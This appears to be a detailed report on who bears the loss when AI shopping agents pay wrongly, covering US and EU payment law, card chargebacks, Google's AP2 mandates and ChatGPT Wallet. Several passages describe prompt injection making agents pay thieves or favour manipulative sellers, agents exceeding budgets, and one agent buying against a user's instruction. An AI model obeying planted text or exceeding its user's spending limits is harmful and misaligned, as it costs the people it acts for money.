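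The deployer may have to handle these claims too. Under Regulation E, a company counts as a financial institution if it holds consumers' accounts, or if it issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. An AI company that does either through its wallet would have to investigate errors and respect the limits on consumers' losses, as a bank does, but one that only passes a card number to a merchant might not.

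Prompt injection falls between a mistake and a takeover. If the family's agent read a hotel review containing hidden text that made it send $1,500 to a thief, the family would argue that the thief made the payment by controlling their software, much as a hacker would. The bank would reply that the thief never had the card details and that the agent used access the family had given it. If a scammer had tricked a human assistant into paying, the bank would probably win.

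The family's argument is strongest if the text made the agent do something unrelated to their request, such as paying a stranger. It is weaker if the text only led the agent to choose one real hotel over another, because choosing a hotel was the agent's job. Resolving the first kind of dispute would also require evidence of what the agent read, which the deployer is more likely to have than the family or the bank.

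### Credit cards and purchases "not delivered as agreed"

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which applies a slightly different test. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

Actual authority comes from what the cardholder said. Implied authority covers what the task reasonably requires, such as paying a booking fee along with the fare. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's conduct leads a merchant to reasonably believe that the agent may buy something. In that case, a private instruction not to buy it may make no difference.

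The credit card rules are worded differently, but the result is nearly the same as for debit cards. Under the official comments, a cardholder who gives someone the card is liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. But if a criminal steals the card number and uses it online, the cardholder owes nothing, because they can be liable for up to $50 only when the issuer has provided a way to identify the user.

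Credit card users, however, can also dispute a purchase they authorised. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lets them dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This covers the wrong item, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place, but not complaints about the quality of something they accepted.

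The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and does not have to contact the merchant first. The issuer then has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Until then, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it.

This helps when the seller gets the order wrong, but not when the agent does. A shop that sends 500 apples when the agent ordered five has not delivered as agreed, but it has if the agent ordered 500 by mistake. The user might refuse the delivery and say she never accepted it, but the regulation's example of a refusal involves goods that did not match the contract. State law determines what counts as acceptance, and might treat the agent's acceptance as the user's own.

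Goodwin expects some users to stretch this right by describing an agent's poor choice as a delivery failure. If the issuer agrees, the merchant usually bears the loss. That would be a bad result when the merchant did nothing wrong and could not have known what the user asked for.

A separate right covers purchases where the merchant misbehaved. Cardholders can bring most claims they have against the merchant, other than tort claims, against the card issuer. The cardholder must have tried to settle the matter with the merchant, the purchase must generally exceed $50, and it must have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law decides where an online purchase took place. The claim can't exceed what the cardholder still owes for the purchase.

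This right could matter when a seller's agent manipulates a buyer's agent. If the airline's agent said the new fare included checked bags and it didn't, the family may have a contract claim to raise against the issuer. If the airline's agent disclosed the change and the family's agent accepted a bad deal, the family probably has no such claim.

### The wrong weekend, paid for in four ways

Suppose the family's agent spends $3,200 of the $5,000 on the non-refundable flights for 12 June. The airline will fly them that weekend but refuses a refund. The table compares this mistake with a criminal takeover of the same agent, assuming the family reports the theft promptly.

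| How the agent paid | Family's likely loss from the wrong weekend | Family's likely loss if a criminal took over the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $3,200, unless a dispute succeeds | $0 |
| Debit card | $3,200, unless card network rules help | $0 to $50 |
| Bank transfer | $3,200 | $0 to $50, but possibly $3,200 for a wire |
| Stablecoin | $3,200 | Possibly $3,200 |

With a credit card, the family can file a dispute and keep the $3,200 while the issuer investigates. They will probably lose if the airline responds, because it sold them the flights the agent ordered. But the airline might find it easier to offer a date change than to answer the dispute.

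A debit card payment leaves the family's account straight away. Regulation E gives no equivalent right to dispute goods that were not delivered as agreed, so any such right has to come from the card network's rules. An ordinary bank transfer usually has no chargeback.

If Article 4A applies to consumers' wires, as banks argue, the family could bear the loss from a wire even if the money was stolen. Article 4A would also govern a company's wire if its purchasing agent paid the wrong supplier.

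A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold the same value as a currency such as the dollar. A stablecoin payment may involve no bank, and the Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain whether Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments. If it doesn't, the family would have to rely on the wallet company's terms or sue.

The agent may also choose how to pay. If the airline offers a 2 per cent discount for stablecoins, an agent told to find the best price could save the family $64 but give up their right to dispute a $3,200 charge. The association expects some agents to favour cheaper payment methods. A user who cares about refunds would have to tell the agent to pay by credit card, which few people are likely to think of.

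The family's best remedy may come from airline rules. For tickets booked directly at least a week before departure, airlines selling in the United States have generally had to either let customers cancel free of charge within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment. A clear summary from the agent right after booking could therefore give the family time to back out, and save them more than any of these payment laws.

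### Whether the user is bound to the seller

Even if the bank owes nothing, the family could try to get out of the contract with the airline. Success would depend on whether the agent could make a contract for them.

The traditional law of agency concerns people who agree to act for others. Agents can bind the person they work for if they have authority, and they owe that person duties of care and loyalty. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the standard American definition, which comes from a legal restatement, requires the agent to consent to the role, which is hard to apply to software. The same restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense.

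The distinction affects who bears the loss. A human assistant who books the wrong weekend might have exceeded her authority, and the airline could then have to show that she appeared to have it. If the program is just a tool, the family made the booking itself and can't argue that the program lacked authority.

Some lawyers still apply agency law by analogy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* contrasts an express instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each with an instruction to place "my regular grocery order", which leaves the agent some discretion. When the firm wrote in October 2025, no court had applied these principles to autonomous AI.

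Many disputes are likely to arise over the agent's discretion, because nobody can list every condition in advance. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never asked for a longer connection, but obviously wanted a ticket they could use. Goodwin thinks the outcome of such cases between the user and the deployer will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

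American law on electronic contracts is clearer about the seller's position. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and nearly every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 lets two parties' "electronic agents" make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The airline can therefore hold the family to a booking that no human saw.

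Section 10 of UETA lets an individual escape the effects of some errors made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives no chance to correct it. The section does not clearly apply to the family, because their own software made the error.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows how a court may treat a program's mistaken trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. After a fault cut off the exchange's normal price data, the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

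Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made an obvious mistake about the price. Under the law of mistake, the trades would be void only if B2C2 had known about the mistake. No human at B2C2 had been watching, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. He had set a very high fallback price in case market data disappeared, but he had not known that anyone would buy at that price by mistake, so the trades stood. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented, reasoning that any trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone wrong.

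The majority's approach suited a program that followed fixed rules. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody writes its offers in advance and its developer knows nothing about the family's holiday. A court might have to consider what the user or the seller knew, or what a reasonable person would have noticed.

None of these approaches would help with the flight booked for the wrong weekend, because the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. They could help with an absurd order, such as 260 portions of nuggets for one person. Lande observes that a human in the kitchen can question such an order, but this safeguard is lost if the restaurant automates its side too.

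### A standing instruction under European law

Under European law, the test is whether the payer consented to the payment, and there is no exception for access that a customer gave away. A payer can consent in advance to a series of payments. Consent must take the form the payer and the bank have agreed.

Who bears the loss therefore depends on how much of the user's instruction reaches the bank. Suppose a family in Lyon tells its bank that an agent may spend up to €5,000 with travel companies. If the agent spends €5,600, the family did not consent to the payment that exceeded the limit, so the bank should refund it. If the family told only the agent about the limit, the bank can reply that its records show a general permission to pay.

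The family has a harder case if the agent books the wrong weekend, because a bank's consent form is unlikely to mention travel dates. The payment would be within the consent the bank received, even though it was not what the family wanted. A more detailed form could change this, and signed records of users' instructions are one way to provide that detail.

Existing EU law also gives some protection against unexpectedly large charges. A payer has eight weeks to reclaim a payment initiated by a merchant if the original authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This could help a user whose agent booked a hotel that then charged twice the quoted price, but not a user whose agent booked the wrong dates at the expected price.

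Users can withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment is unauthorised. Cases where hidden text tricks an agent into paying a thief should also be easier to deal with under the coming Payment Services Regulation than under Regulation E, because Article 49's rule on payments changed by a third party could cover them.

If a European user gives an agent their banking password, the bank could also argue that the user broke their duty to keep it safe and was grossly negligent. The user would avoid much of this risk by connecting the agent through a licensed payment company that accesses the account with their consent.

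### Approving a payment before anyone knows what it is

Strong customer authentication causes a more immediate problem for agents in Europe. Article 85(8) of the new regulation keeps an existing requirement to link the approval of a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. For example, the user sees "€480 to Air Example" on their phone and approves it with a fingerprint. The resulting code works only for that payment. If anyone changes the amount or payee, the user must approve it again.

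This prevents a thief who intercepts an approval from using it to send money elsewhere. But it works only if the user knows the amount and the payee when they approve the payment. A user who says on Monday "find us flights for under €2,000" doesn't know which airline the agent will choose on Wednesday, or what the fare will be.

None of the ways around this works well. The agent can ask the user to approve each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does, but then the user has to be available when the agent finds a good fare. Existing exemptions cover some small payments, payments to payees the user has already marked as trusted, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, but an agent shopping for a holiday will often need to make a large payment to a company the family has never used.

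The user could also authenticate once, when giving a merchant permission to collect later payments. That works for a subscription, but here the agent hasn't chosen the merchant yet. A deployer could act as the merchant, collecting money from the user and paying the airline, but it would take on more responsibility for refunds.

If a bank does not require strong authentication, the customer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents pay without strong authentication therefore risks bearing the loss itself, which gives banks a financial reason to be cautious.

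Approving each purchase would also catch fewer mistakes than it seems to, because the law requires only that the user see the amount and the payee. The parents could approve "€3,000 to Air Example" without noticing that the flights were for the wrong weekend. If the law ever allows broader approvals, including the details that matter to the user may do more good than still requiring a separate fingerprint for every payment.

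British law has similar authentication rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons says these rules were designed for payments that humans initiate and do not suit agents that make many payments. It expects new rules on consent and a clear way of allocating liability. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, asks how payment providers will check that an agent is legitimate and that its payments match the payer's instructions.

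In March 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reported. In July the FCA's *The Mills Review*, which covers AI in retail finance, described the central challenge as balancing delegation against control of AI's autonomy.

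That month HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments needed updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the government plans to move the authentication rules into the FCA's rulebook, according to Linklaters. The FCA should then be able to amend them without new legislation.

HM Treasury also proposes giving licensed payment companies the right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments whose amounts and timing can vary. Such a mandate could let the bank enforce a spending limit without approving every purchase, although HM Treasury did not design it for AI agents. The government also wants the same set of regulated activities to cover payments in ordinary money and in stablecoins.

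The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, does not seem to have said in 2026 whether an AI agent can approve a payment. In November 2025 it said it saw no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow, but that statement was about how the EU's AI Act fits with banking and payments law.

### How often buying agents go wrong

Nobody publishes the share of real agent purchases that go wrong. Experiments give some idea of what can happen, but they mostly use pretend money and test models that developers have since replaced.

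In one of the largest tests, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents received requests, such as for a meal with particular dishes, then searched for businesses, messaged them and paid. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and what each business offered, so they could measure how good the purchases were.

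The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A longer list of search results did not lead to better purchases, because most agents still contacted only a few businesses. An agent like this could choose badly without exceeding any limit its user set.

The same researchers let some businesses try to manipulate the customer agents, with methods ranging from invented awards to planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses when faced with planted instructions. A user's risk therefore depended heavily on the deployer's choice of model, which most users would have no way to judge.

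Sellers can influence agents without planting instructions. Allouah and colleagues (2025) set up a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page affected the agents' choices, and small changes to its description could raise its sales substantially. This will be hard for the law to deal with, because a seller who rewrites an honest description to appeal to agents has done nothing obviously wrong.

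In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had AI agents negotiate over consumer goods on behalf of buyers and sellers. Some buying agents exceeded the budgets they were given or accepted unreasonable deals, and stronger models generally got better results for their users. A spending limit written in a prompt is therefore less reliable than one that the bank or card issuer enforces.

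Anthropic's tests of an agent that uses a web browser suggest that defences against planted text can improve quickly. In August 2025 the company reported that attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without special protections and 11.2 per cent with them, across 123 test cases. That November it reported a success rate of about 1 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections. The tests differed, so the figures do not show exactly how much the agent improved.

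An attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time in a test also does not mean that 1 per cent of purchases will go wrong, because most web pages contain no attack. But an attacker can place the same text where thousands of agents will read it. If 50,000 agents read it and 1 per cent of them, or 500, each send $200, the thief collects $100,000. A scammer who deceives people directly would have to persuade those 500 victims one at a time.

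## Card network rules and signed instructions for agents

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing with a card, the merchant can bear the loss even if it did nothing wrong. US statutes give cardholders some rights against their bank, but the rules of Visa, Mastercard and American Express largely determine which company pays after that. Merchants must accept those rules to take cards.

### How a chargeback reaches the merchant

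Suppose a man asks his AI agent for a medium jacket, and it orders a large one for $80 from a shop that doesn't take returns on sale items. If he complains to the bank that issued his card and the bank accepts his complaint, it credits him $80 and reclaims the money through the card network from the shop's payment provider, which takes it from the shop. The shop usually also pays a dispute fee, and it may not get the jacket back.

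The shop can contest the chargeback by sending evidence, such as the order, the delivery record and its returns policy. If the two sides still disagree, they can ask the network for a ruling, but the loser pays fees that can reach hundreds of dollars, so hardly anyone does this for a purchase as small as a jacket. If the shop has gone out of business, its payment provider bears the loss.

The shop should win the dispute, because it delivered what the agent ordered, but responding may cost more than it recovers. If responding to a dispute over an $80 sale takes $30 of staff time and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the shop recovers $32 on average, a gain of $2. At a 35 per cent success rate, it would lose $2 on average and does better to give up. An airline with $3,200 at stake would respond in either case. Merchants will therefore probably bear the losses from many of the small mistakes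 that agents make, even when the rules favour the merchant.

Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, says that banks tend to side with the cardholder when there is no signed record of what the cardholder authorised. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that argues for merchants and so has an interest in making this claim. The claim is still plausible, since a bank would rather charge a merchant than annoy its own customer.

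Who bears the loss also depends on the kind of complaint the bank files. In ordinary online card fraud, the merchant normally bears the loss, but the issuing bank bears it if it authenticated the cardholder. Suresh says that fraud on agent purchases generally follows the existing rules for authenticated payments, so the issuing bank bears the loss if the agent authenticated properly. But a complaint about the goods still goes to the merchant. "My agent bought something I never asked for" could arguably be either kind of complaint, and the bank that chooses the category has money at stake.

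Chargebacks don't help the deceived father or clerk, because they sent bank transfers. If a criminal used a synthetic face to approve a card purchase, the cardholder would be an ordinary fraud victim, and the issuing bank would probably bear the loss because the purchase looked properly authenticated.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

A better record of what the shopper wanted would make these disputes easier to decide. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide such a record, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user told an agent it may buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the record.

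AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a $199 pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9. If the shopper isn't there when the agent pays, the purchase works like this:

1. The shopper tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which lists the acceptable items and shops, and a payment mandate, which can limit the amount, the payee and the card.
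2. A screen that runs on ordinary fixed code, with no language model involved, shows her both drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them. In the example, the checkout mandate expires after an hour, and only her agent can use it.
3. She leaves. The agent finds the trainers, and the shop signs a checkout that states the item, the price and the terms, including 30-day returns.
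4. The agent signs final versions of both mandates, which tie them to that exact checkout.
5. Her wallet provider checks the payment mandate against her limits and issues a token, a substitute for her card number.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against her limits and requests payment. Its payment provider checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The issuing bank approves the payment. The shop and its payment provider each sign a receipt.

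If the shopper is present, she approves the finished checkout herself. A shop that isn't sure it can meet her request can also call her back to confirm the purchase.

| Record | Who signs it | What it shows | Who may be able to produce it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The shopper, then the agent | Her limits, and the shop's signed checkout | The agent or the shop |
| Payment mandate | The shopper, then the agent | Payee, amount, card, and a code that identifies the checkout | The agent, the wallet provider, the network or the shop's payment provider |
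| Checkout receipt | The shop | Whether the shop accepted the order | The agent or the shop |
| Payment receipt | The shop's payment provider | Whether the payment succeeded | The agent, the wallet provider, the network or the shop's payment provider |

The issuing bank sees much less than the shop. It may receive the payment mandate, which identifies the purchase only by a code calculated from the checkout. This keeps the customer's shopping private, but the bank can't notice when an agent orders the wrong size. The bank can learn that software made the purchase. PayPal explained that, under an earlier version of the protocol, the payment mandate showed banks that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

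If she disputes the charge, an investigator can recalculate the code from the checkout and confirm that the four records belong together. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how long companies must keep the records, how a bank obtains them, or how to use them to settle a dispute. The bank would need the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent's provider, and either might be slow to hand over a record that hurts its case.

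### What the signatures prove

Valid records prove that someone who controlled the signing key approved certain limits, and that the shop sold something within them. A shopper who approved the gold trainers couldn't plausibly claim that her agent had acted outside her instructions. The records would also protect her if the agent ordered two pairs when the mandate allowed one, because the shop should have rejected the order.

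A signed mandate does not prove that the agent understood the user, because the agent drafts it and can introduce a mistake before the user signs. Suppose the parents in the holiday example ask for the weekend of 19 June, and the agent drafts a mandate for flights on 12 June. They can catch the error on the approval screen, but if they approve it in a hurry, the airline has signed evidence that they wanted 12 June, and they are worse off than they would be without a mandate.

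AP2 defines limits on items, shops, amounts and payment dates, among other things, but none on whether a purchase is good value or a flight booking leaves enough time to change planes. The simulated agents in Microsoft's experiment that favoured whichever offer arrived first could have stayed within limits like these. Companies can define new kinds of limit, and a shop that doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. UCP, a companion standard for shopping through agents, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds, so neither is meant to protect the user from a bad purchase.

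The shopper may not hold the signing key. In one version of AP2, the agent's provider signs for her after its app obtains her approval. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for her approval, and the provider may be the company she blames for the loss.

Mandates are more useful against planted text. When the hotel review's hidden text prompts the agent to pay a thief $1,500, the wallet provider should refuse the payment because the thief isn't on the list of approved payees. Mandates do little if the text only steers the agent from one approved hotel to another.

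These protections also depend on every company in the chain using the protocol. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the shop that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop's record of a valid order, the agent provider's record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record of the charge are all accurate, but nothing links them.

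The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

### What the networks and OpenAI have promised

So far the card networks have built ways for agents to pay, but have said much less about who pays for agents' mistakes.

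| Company | What it has announced | How far it has got | Who bears an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | A single connection for agent platforms; spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants | Began piloting the connection in April 2026; cards work in ChatGPT Wallet | The usual dispute rules apply |
| Mastercard | Agent purchases under merchants' existing card agreements; a signed record called Verifiable Intent | Some payment processors have integrated it; cards work in ChatGPT Wallet | Largely unsettled |
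| American Express | Protection for cardholders when registered agents buy for them | Its first integration is ChatGPT Wallet | The cardholder has a promise of protection, but the merchant's share is unsettled |
| OpenAI | Eventually, purchases without individual approval, within limits the user sets | Wallet requires approval of every purchase | The card's existing protections apply |

Visa's position is the clearest. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that its product chief, Jack Forestell, said disputes would depend, as for any other purchase, on whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. He said the answer might change if both had done their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". An agent booking the wrong weekend fits that description. Forestell said Visa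 is changing its tokens and data collection to prevent such problems, which leaves open who pays when one occurs.

American Express has promised cardholders the most protection. It usually issues its own cards as well as running the network, so it can offer this without persuading thousands of banks to agree. But as Suresh notes, the promise leaves open how much of the loss the merchant bears when the dispute is about the agent's behaviour. American Express could bear the loss itself or charge it back to the merchant.

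OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with all three networks on 13 November 2026, for American subscribers to its Pro plan. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. This creates a record of what the user allowed. The network then issues a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

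OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their card's protections "for eligible disputes", such as those over a defective item. Merchants remain responsible for delivery, returns and customer service. Disputes therefore remain between the cardholder, the issuing bank and the merchant, as if the user had shopped without an agent. A parent who approved flights for 12 June on a screen that listed them would have a weak case for a dispute, and OpenAI's record would help the airline.

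OpenAI's earlier shopping standard had a similar arrangement. Justt's *Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP* says that the shop remained the "merchant of record" (the seller for the purposes of the card payment) and bore full liability for disputes.

OpenAI's contract with users seems to make them bear the risk of mistakes. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the service terms as making users liable for what OpenAI's agents, called "dots", buy for them. That is a paraphrase, and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate Wallet terms that may add to or qualify this rule. The contract doesn't remove the user's rights against the card issuer, so it would not prevent a chargeback. It matters more if the user tries to claim against OpenAI.

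OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). This would raise the hardest questions about who bears a loss, because the user would see the limits but not each purchase before it is made.

Merchants can avoid the risk by refusing to sell to agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said in the week of the Wallet launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon already stops them from buying on its site. Both companies may have other reasons, such as wanting to deal with customers directly. Some merchants will block agents by accident. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that retailers who tuned their defences to stop automated checkout now have to tell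 wanted bots from unwanted ones.

### How chip cards moved the loss

Card networks have previously changed who bears fraud losses through liability shifts, which are rules that move a loss to the party that did not adopt a required safeguard. The best-known liability shift encouraged American banks and shops to adopt chip cards that follow the EMV (Europay, Mastercard and Visa) standard.

Before October 2015, if a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in an American shop, the issuing bank normally bore the loss. From then on, it depended on who had adopted the chip:

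| The real card | The shop's terminal | Who paid before | Who paid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no chip | With or without a chip reader | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |
| Has a chip | No chip reader | Issuing bank | Merchant |
| Has a chip | Chip reader in use | Issuing bank | Issuing bank |

Cardholders' protection did not change, but a shop without a chip reader now risked paying for fraud that the banks issuing the cards used to cover. Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million by 2019. It also reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87 per cent at merchants that had upgraded. That figure probably overstates the effect on total fraud, because criminals could use copied cards at shops that had not upgraded.

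They could also go online, where a chip doesn't protect the card. A 2018 Federal Reserve study, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total went up. Part of the rise in remote fraud came from the growth of online shopping.

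Something similar had happened in Britain after its own liability shift in 2005. Fraud by internet, phone and mail order rose from £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008, according to APACS, then the payment industry's trade body. Losses from counterfeit cards also rose, from £130 million to £170 million, partly because criminals used copies of British cards in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe. Counterfeit losses fell sharply after 2008, as more countries adopted chips.

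Some merchants sued the networks over the American change, saying that they had bought chip terminals but had to pay for fraud while they waited for certification. The networks gave petrol stations, where replacing the pumps was expensive, until 2021 to switch.

### What a rule for agents would reward

No liability shift for agent purchases exists yet, according to Suresh. EMVCo, which maintains the chip card specifications, has set up a task force on how those specifications could support agents.

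The signed mandate is the obvious safeguard to reward. If a customer later said the agent had made a mistake, the merchant would bear the loss unless it had checked a valid mandate before the sale. This rule would give merchants a strong reason to adopt signed mandates and make false claims about rogue agents harder to make.

But rewarding chips reduced the fraud itself, at least in shops, because a chip makes a copied card much harder to use. A mandate can stop an agent from spending $5,600 when the limit is $5,000, but when an agent misunderstands a request, the mandate mostly just records the misunderstanding. If the networks rewarded mandates alone, the cost of the wrong weekend would move from the airline to the family or their bank, and agents might book the wrong weekend just as often.

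Reducing those mistakes takes a better agent, which is mainly up to the deployer. Card network rules bind banks and payment providers directly, and merchants through their contracts, but a deployer may be none of these. The networks still have some power over deployers, because an agent using a service like Wallet can't pay without a token from the network. They could issue tokens only to deployers that agree to bear part of the loss when a purchase contradicts the user's request.

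To apply that rule, someone would need the user's own words as well as the mandate. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the original request alongside the limits derived from it. If the parents wrote 19 June and the mandate has 12 June, the agent made the mistake. The weakness is that the provider would be keeping the evidence against itself, so it would need records it couldn't secretly alter.

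A milder approach, which Suresh describes, is to score each agent's reputation on measures such as its return and chargeback rates. Merchants could then, for example, require human confirmation above a certain amount. This would put some pressure on deployers whose agents often buy the wrong thing. It would work slowly for new agents, which have no record, and a high return rate might only mean that an agent's users buy a lot of clothes, which are often returned.

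### Bank transfers and stablecoins

A user who paid by bank transfer has no chargeback and depends on the seller to refund the money voluntarily. A seller who delivered what the agent ordered has little reason to do so.

Stablecoin payments offer even less protection. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that uses x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. An agent requests something from a website, such as a data file, and the website replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer and repeats its request. The website, or a service working for it, checks the transfer, submits it to a blockchain and delivers the file. The whole process can take a few seconds.

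The buyer can't reverse the transfer once it has gone through. The seller may choose to return the money, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, which occasionally helps after a theft. But x402 has no built-in process for a user who says the agent bought the wrong file. If the purchase also used an AP2 mandate, the user would have good evidence but would still need a court or company willing to act on it.

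For tiny payments this is reasonable, because handling one dispute over a one-cent file would cost more than thousands of such files. But an agent stuck in a loop that buys the same file 100,000 times spends $1,000, and no single payment is worth disputing. A limit on the total budget, which AP2 allows, protects the user better here than any right to complain afterwards.

Stablecoins' lack of chargebacks is harder to justify for a $3,200 flight, but merchants may prefer it. Suppose an airline pays 2.5 per cent in card fees and loses another 1 per cent of its agent sales to chargebacks. If stablecoins cost nothing to accept, the airline could offer agents looking for the lowest price a discount of up to 3.5 per cent for paying with them and be no worse off. Stricter card rules for agents could therefore push purchases towards payments with no dispute process, much as chip cards pushed fraud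 online.

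## Claims against the makers and operators of AI systems

A user left with the cost of an agent's mistake, or a bank that has refunded a deepfake victim, may try to recover the money from the AI company involved. Unlike the thief, the company is usually easy to find and able to pay, but most of these claims would probably fail today. The main exceptions come from payment law, which treats some agent providers as payment companies.

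### What the user agreed to

Suppose the parents in the holiday example subscribe to the agent that booked $3,200 of flights for the wrong weekend. Their most obvious claim is for breach of contract, but the contract gives them little basis for one. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day the company launched ChatGPT Wallet, make users responsible for what its agents do and for "transactions made on your behalf". Users must also give suitable purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. The family is left to ask the bank for a refund, which it can usually refuse because they gave the agent access.

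Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make users responsible for everything the agent does for them and require them to accept that its actions may not "be error free or operate as you intended". A user who has agreed to this will struggle to show that a mistaken booking broke a promise by Anthropic.

Both companies also cap what they owe. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, set the limit at the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts only six months of fees. For someone who has subscribed for at least a year, the caps work out like this:

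| Subscription | The most OpenAI would owe | The most Anthropic would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $100 |
| $20 a month | $240 | $120 |
| $200 a month | $2,400 | $1,200 |

On a $20 plan with OpenAI, the family would bear at least $2,960 of the $3,200, even if they proved that the company had broken the contract.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, which probably include a hotel deposit the family forfeits because they have no flights, but not the cost of the flights themselves. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well. Read literally, its terms mean that it owes nothing, and the cap matters only where the law does not allow it to exclude all liability.

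OpenAI also requires private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account, and forbids class actions. Small claims courts are an exception, so the family could sue there for the $3,200 without a lawyer, but the cap would still apply. The ban on class actions matters more when one piece of planted text affects many users. If 500 users lost $200 each and hired the same lawyers, their claims would be arbitrated in at least ten batches, since each batch is limited to 50 people.

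A bank that has refunded its customer can sometimes take over the customer's claim, but the same cap would normally apply. Under Anthropic's terms, the user could end up bearing the cost, because users agree to cover the company's losses from claims over the agent's actions. OpenAI asks this only of businesses.

A user could still argue that the deployer is the user's agent in the traditional legal sense, and so owes the user duties of care and loyalty. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products, classified all four as implicitly placing risk on users. It found an express clause denying any agency relationship only in OpenAI's separate agreement for businesses. The argument would be most useful against a deployer whose AI agent favoured sellers that paid it commission, and less useful when the AI agent misread a date, which involves no disloyalty.

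### How far consumer law overrides the terms

These limits apply only as far as the law permits. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, does not let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for fraud or wilful injury, and California courts can refuse to enforce terms they find unconscionable. The rule on fraud does not help a family whose agent got the date wrong by mistake.

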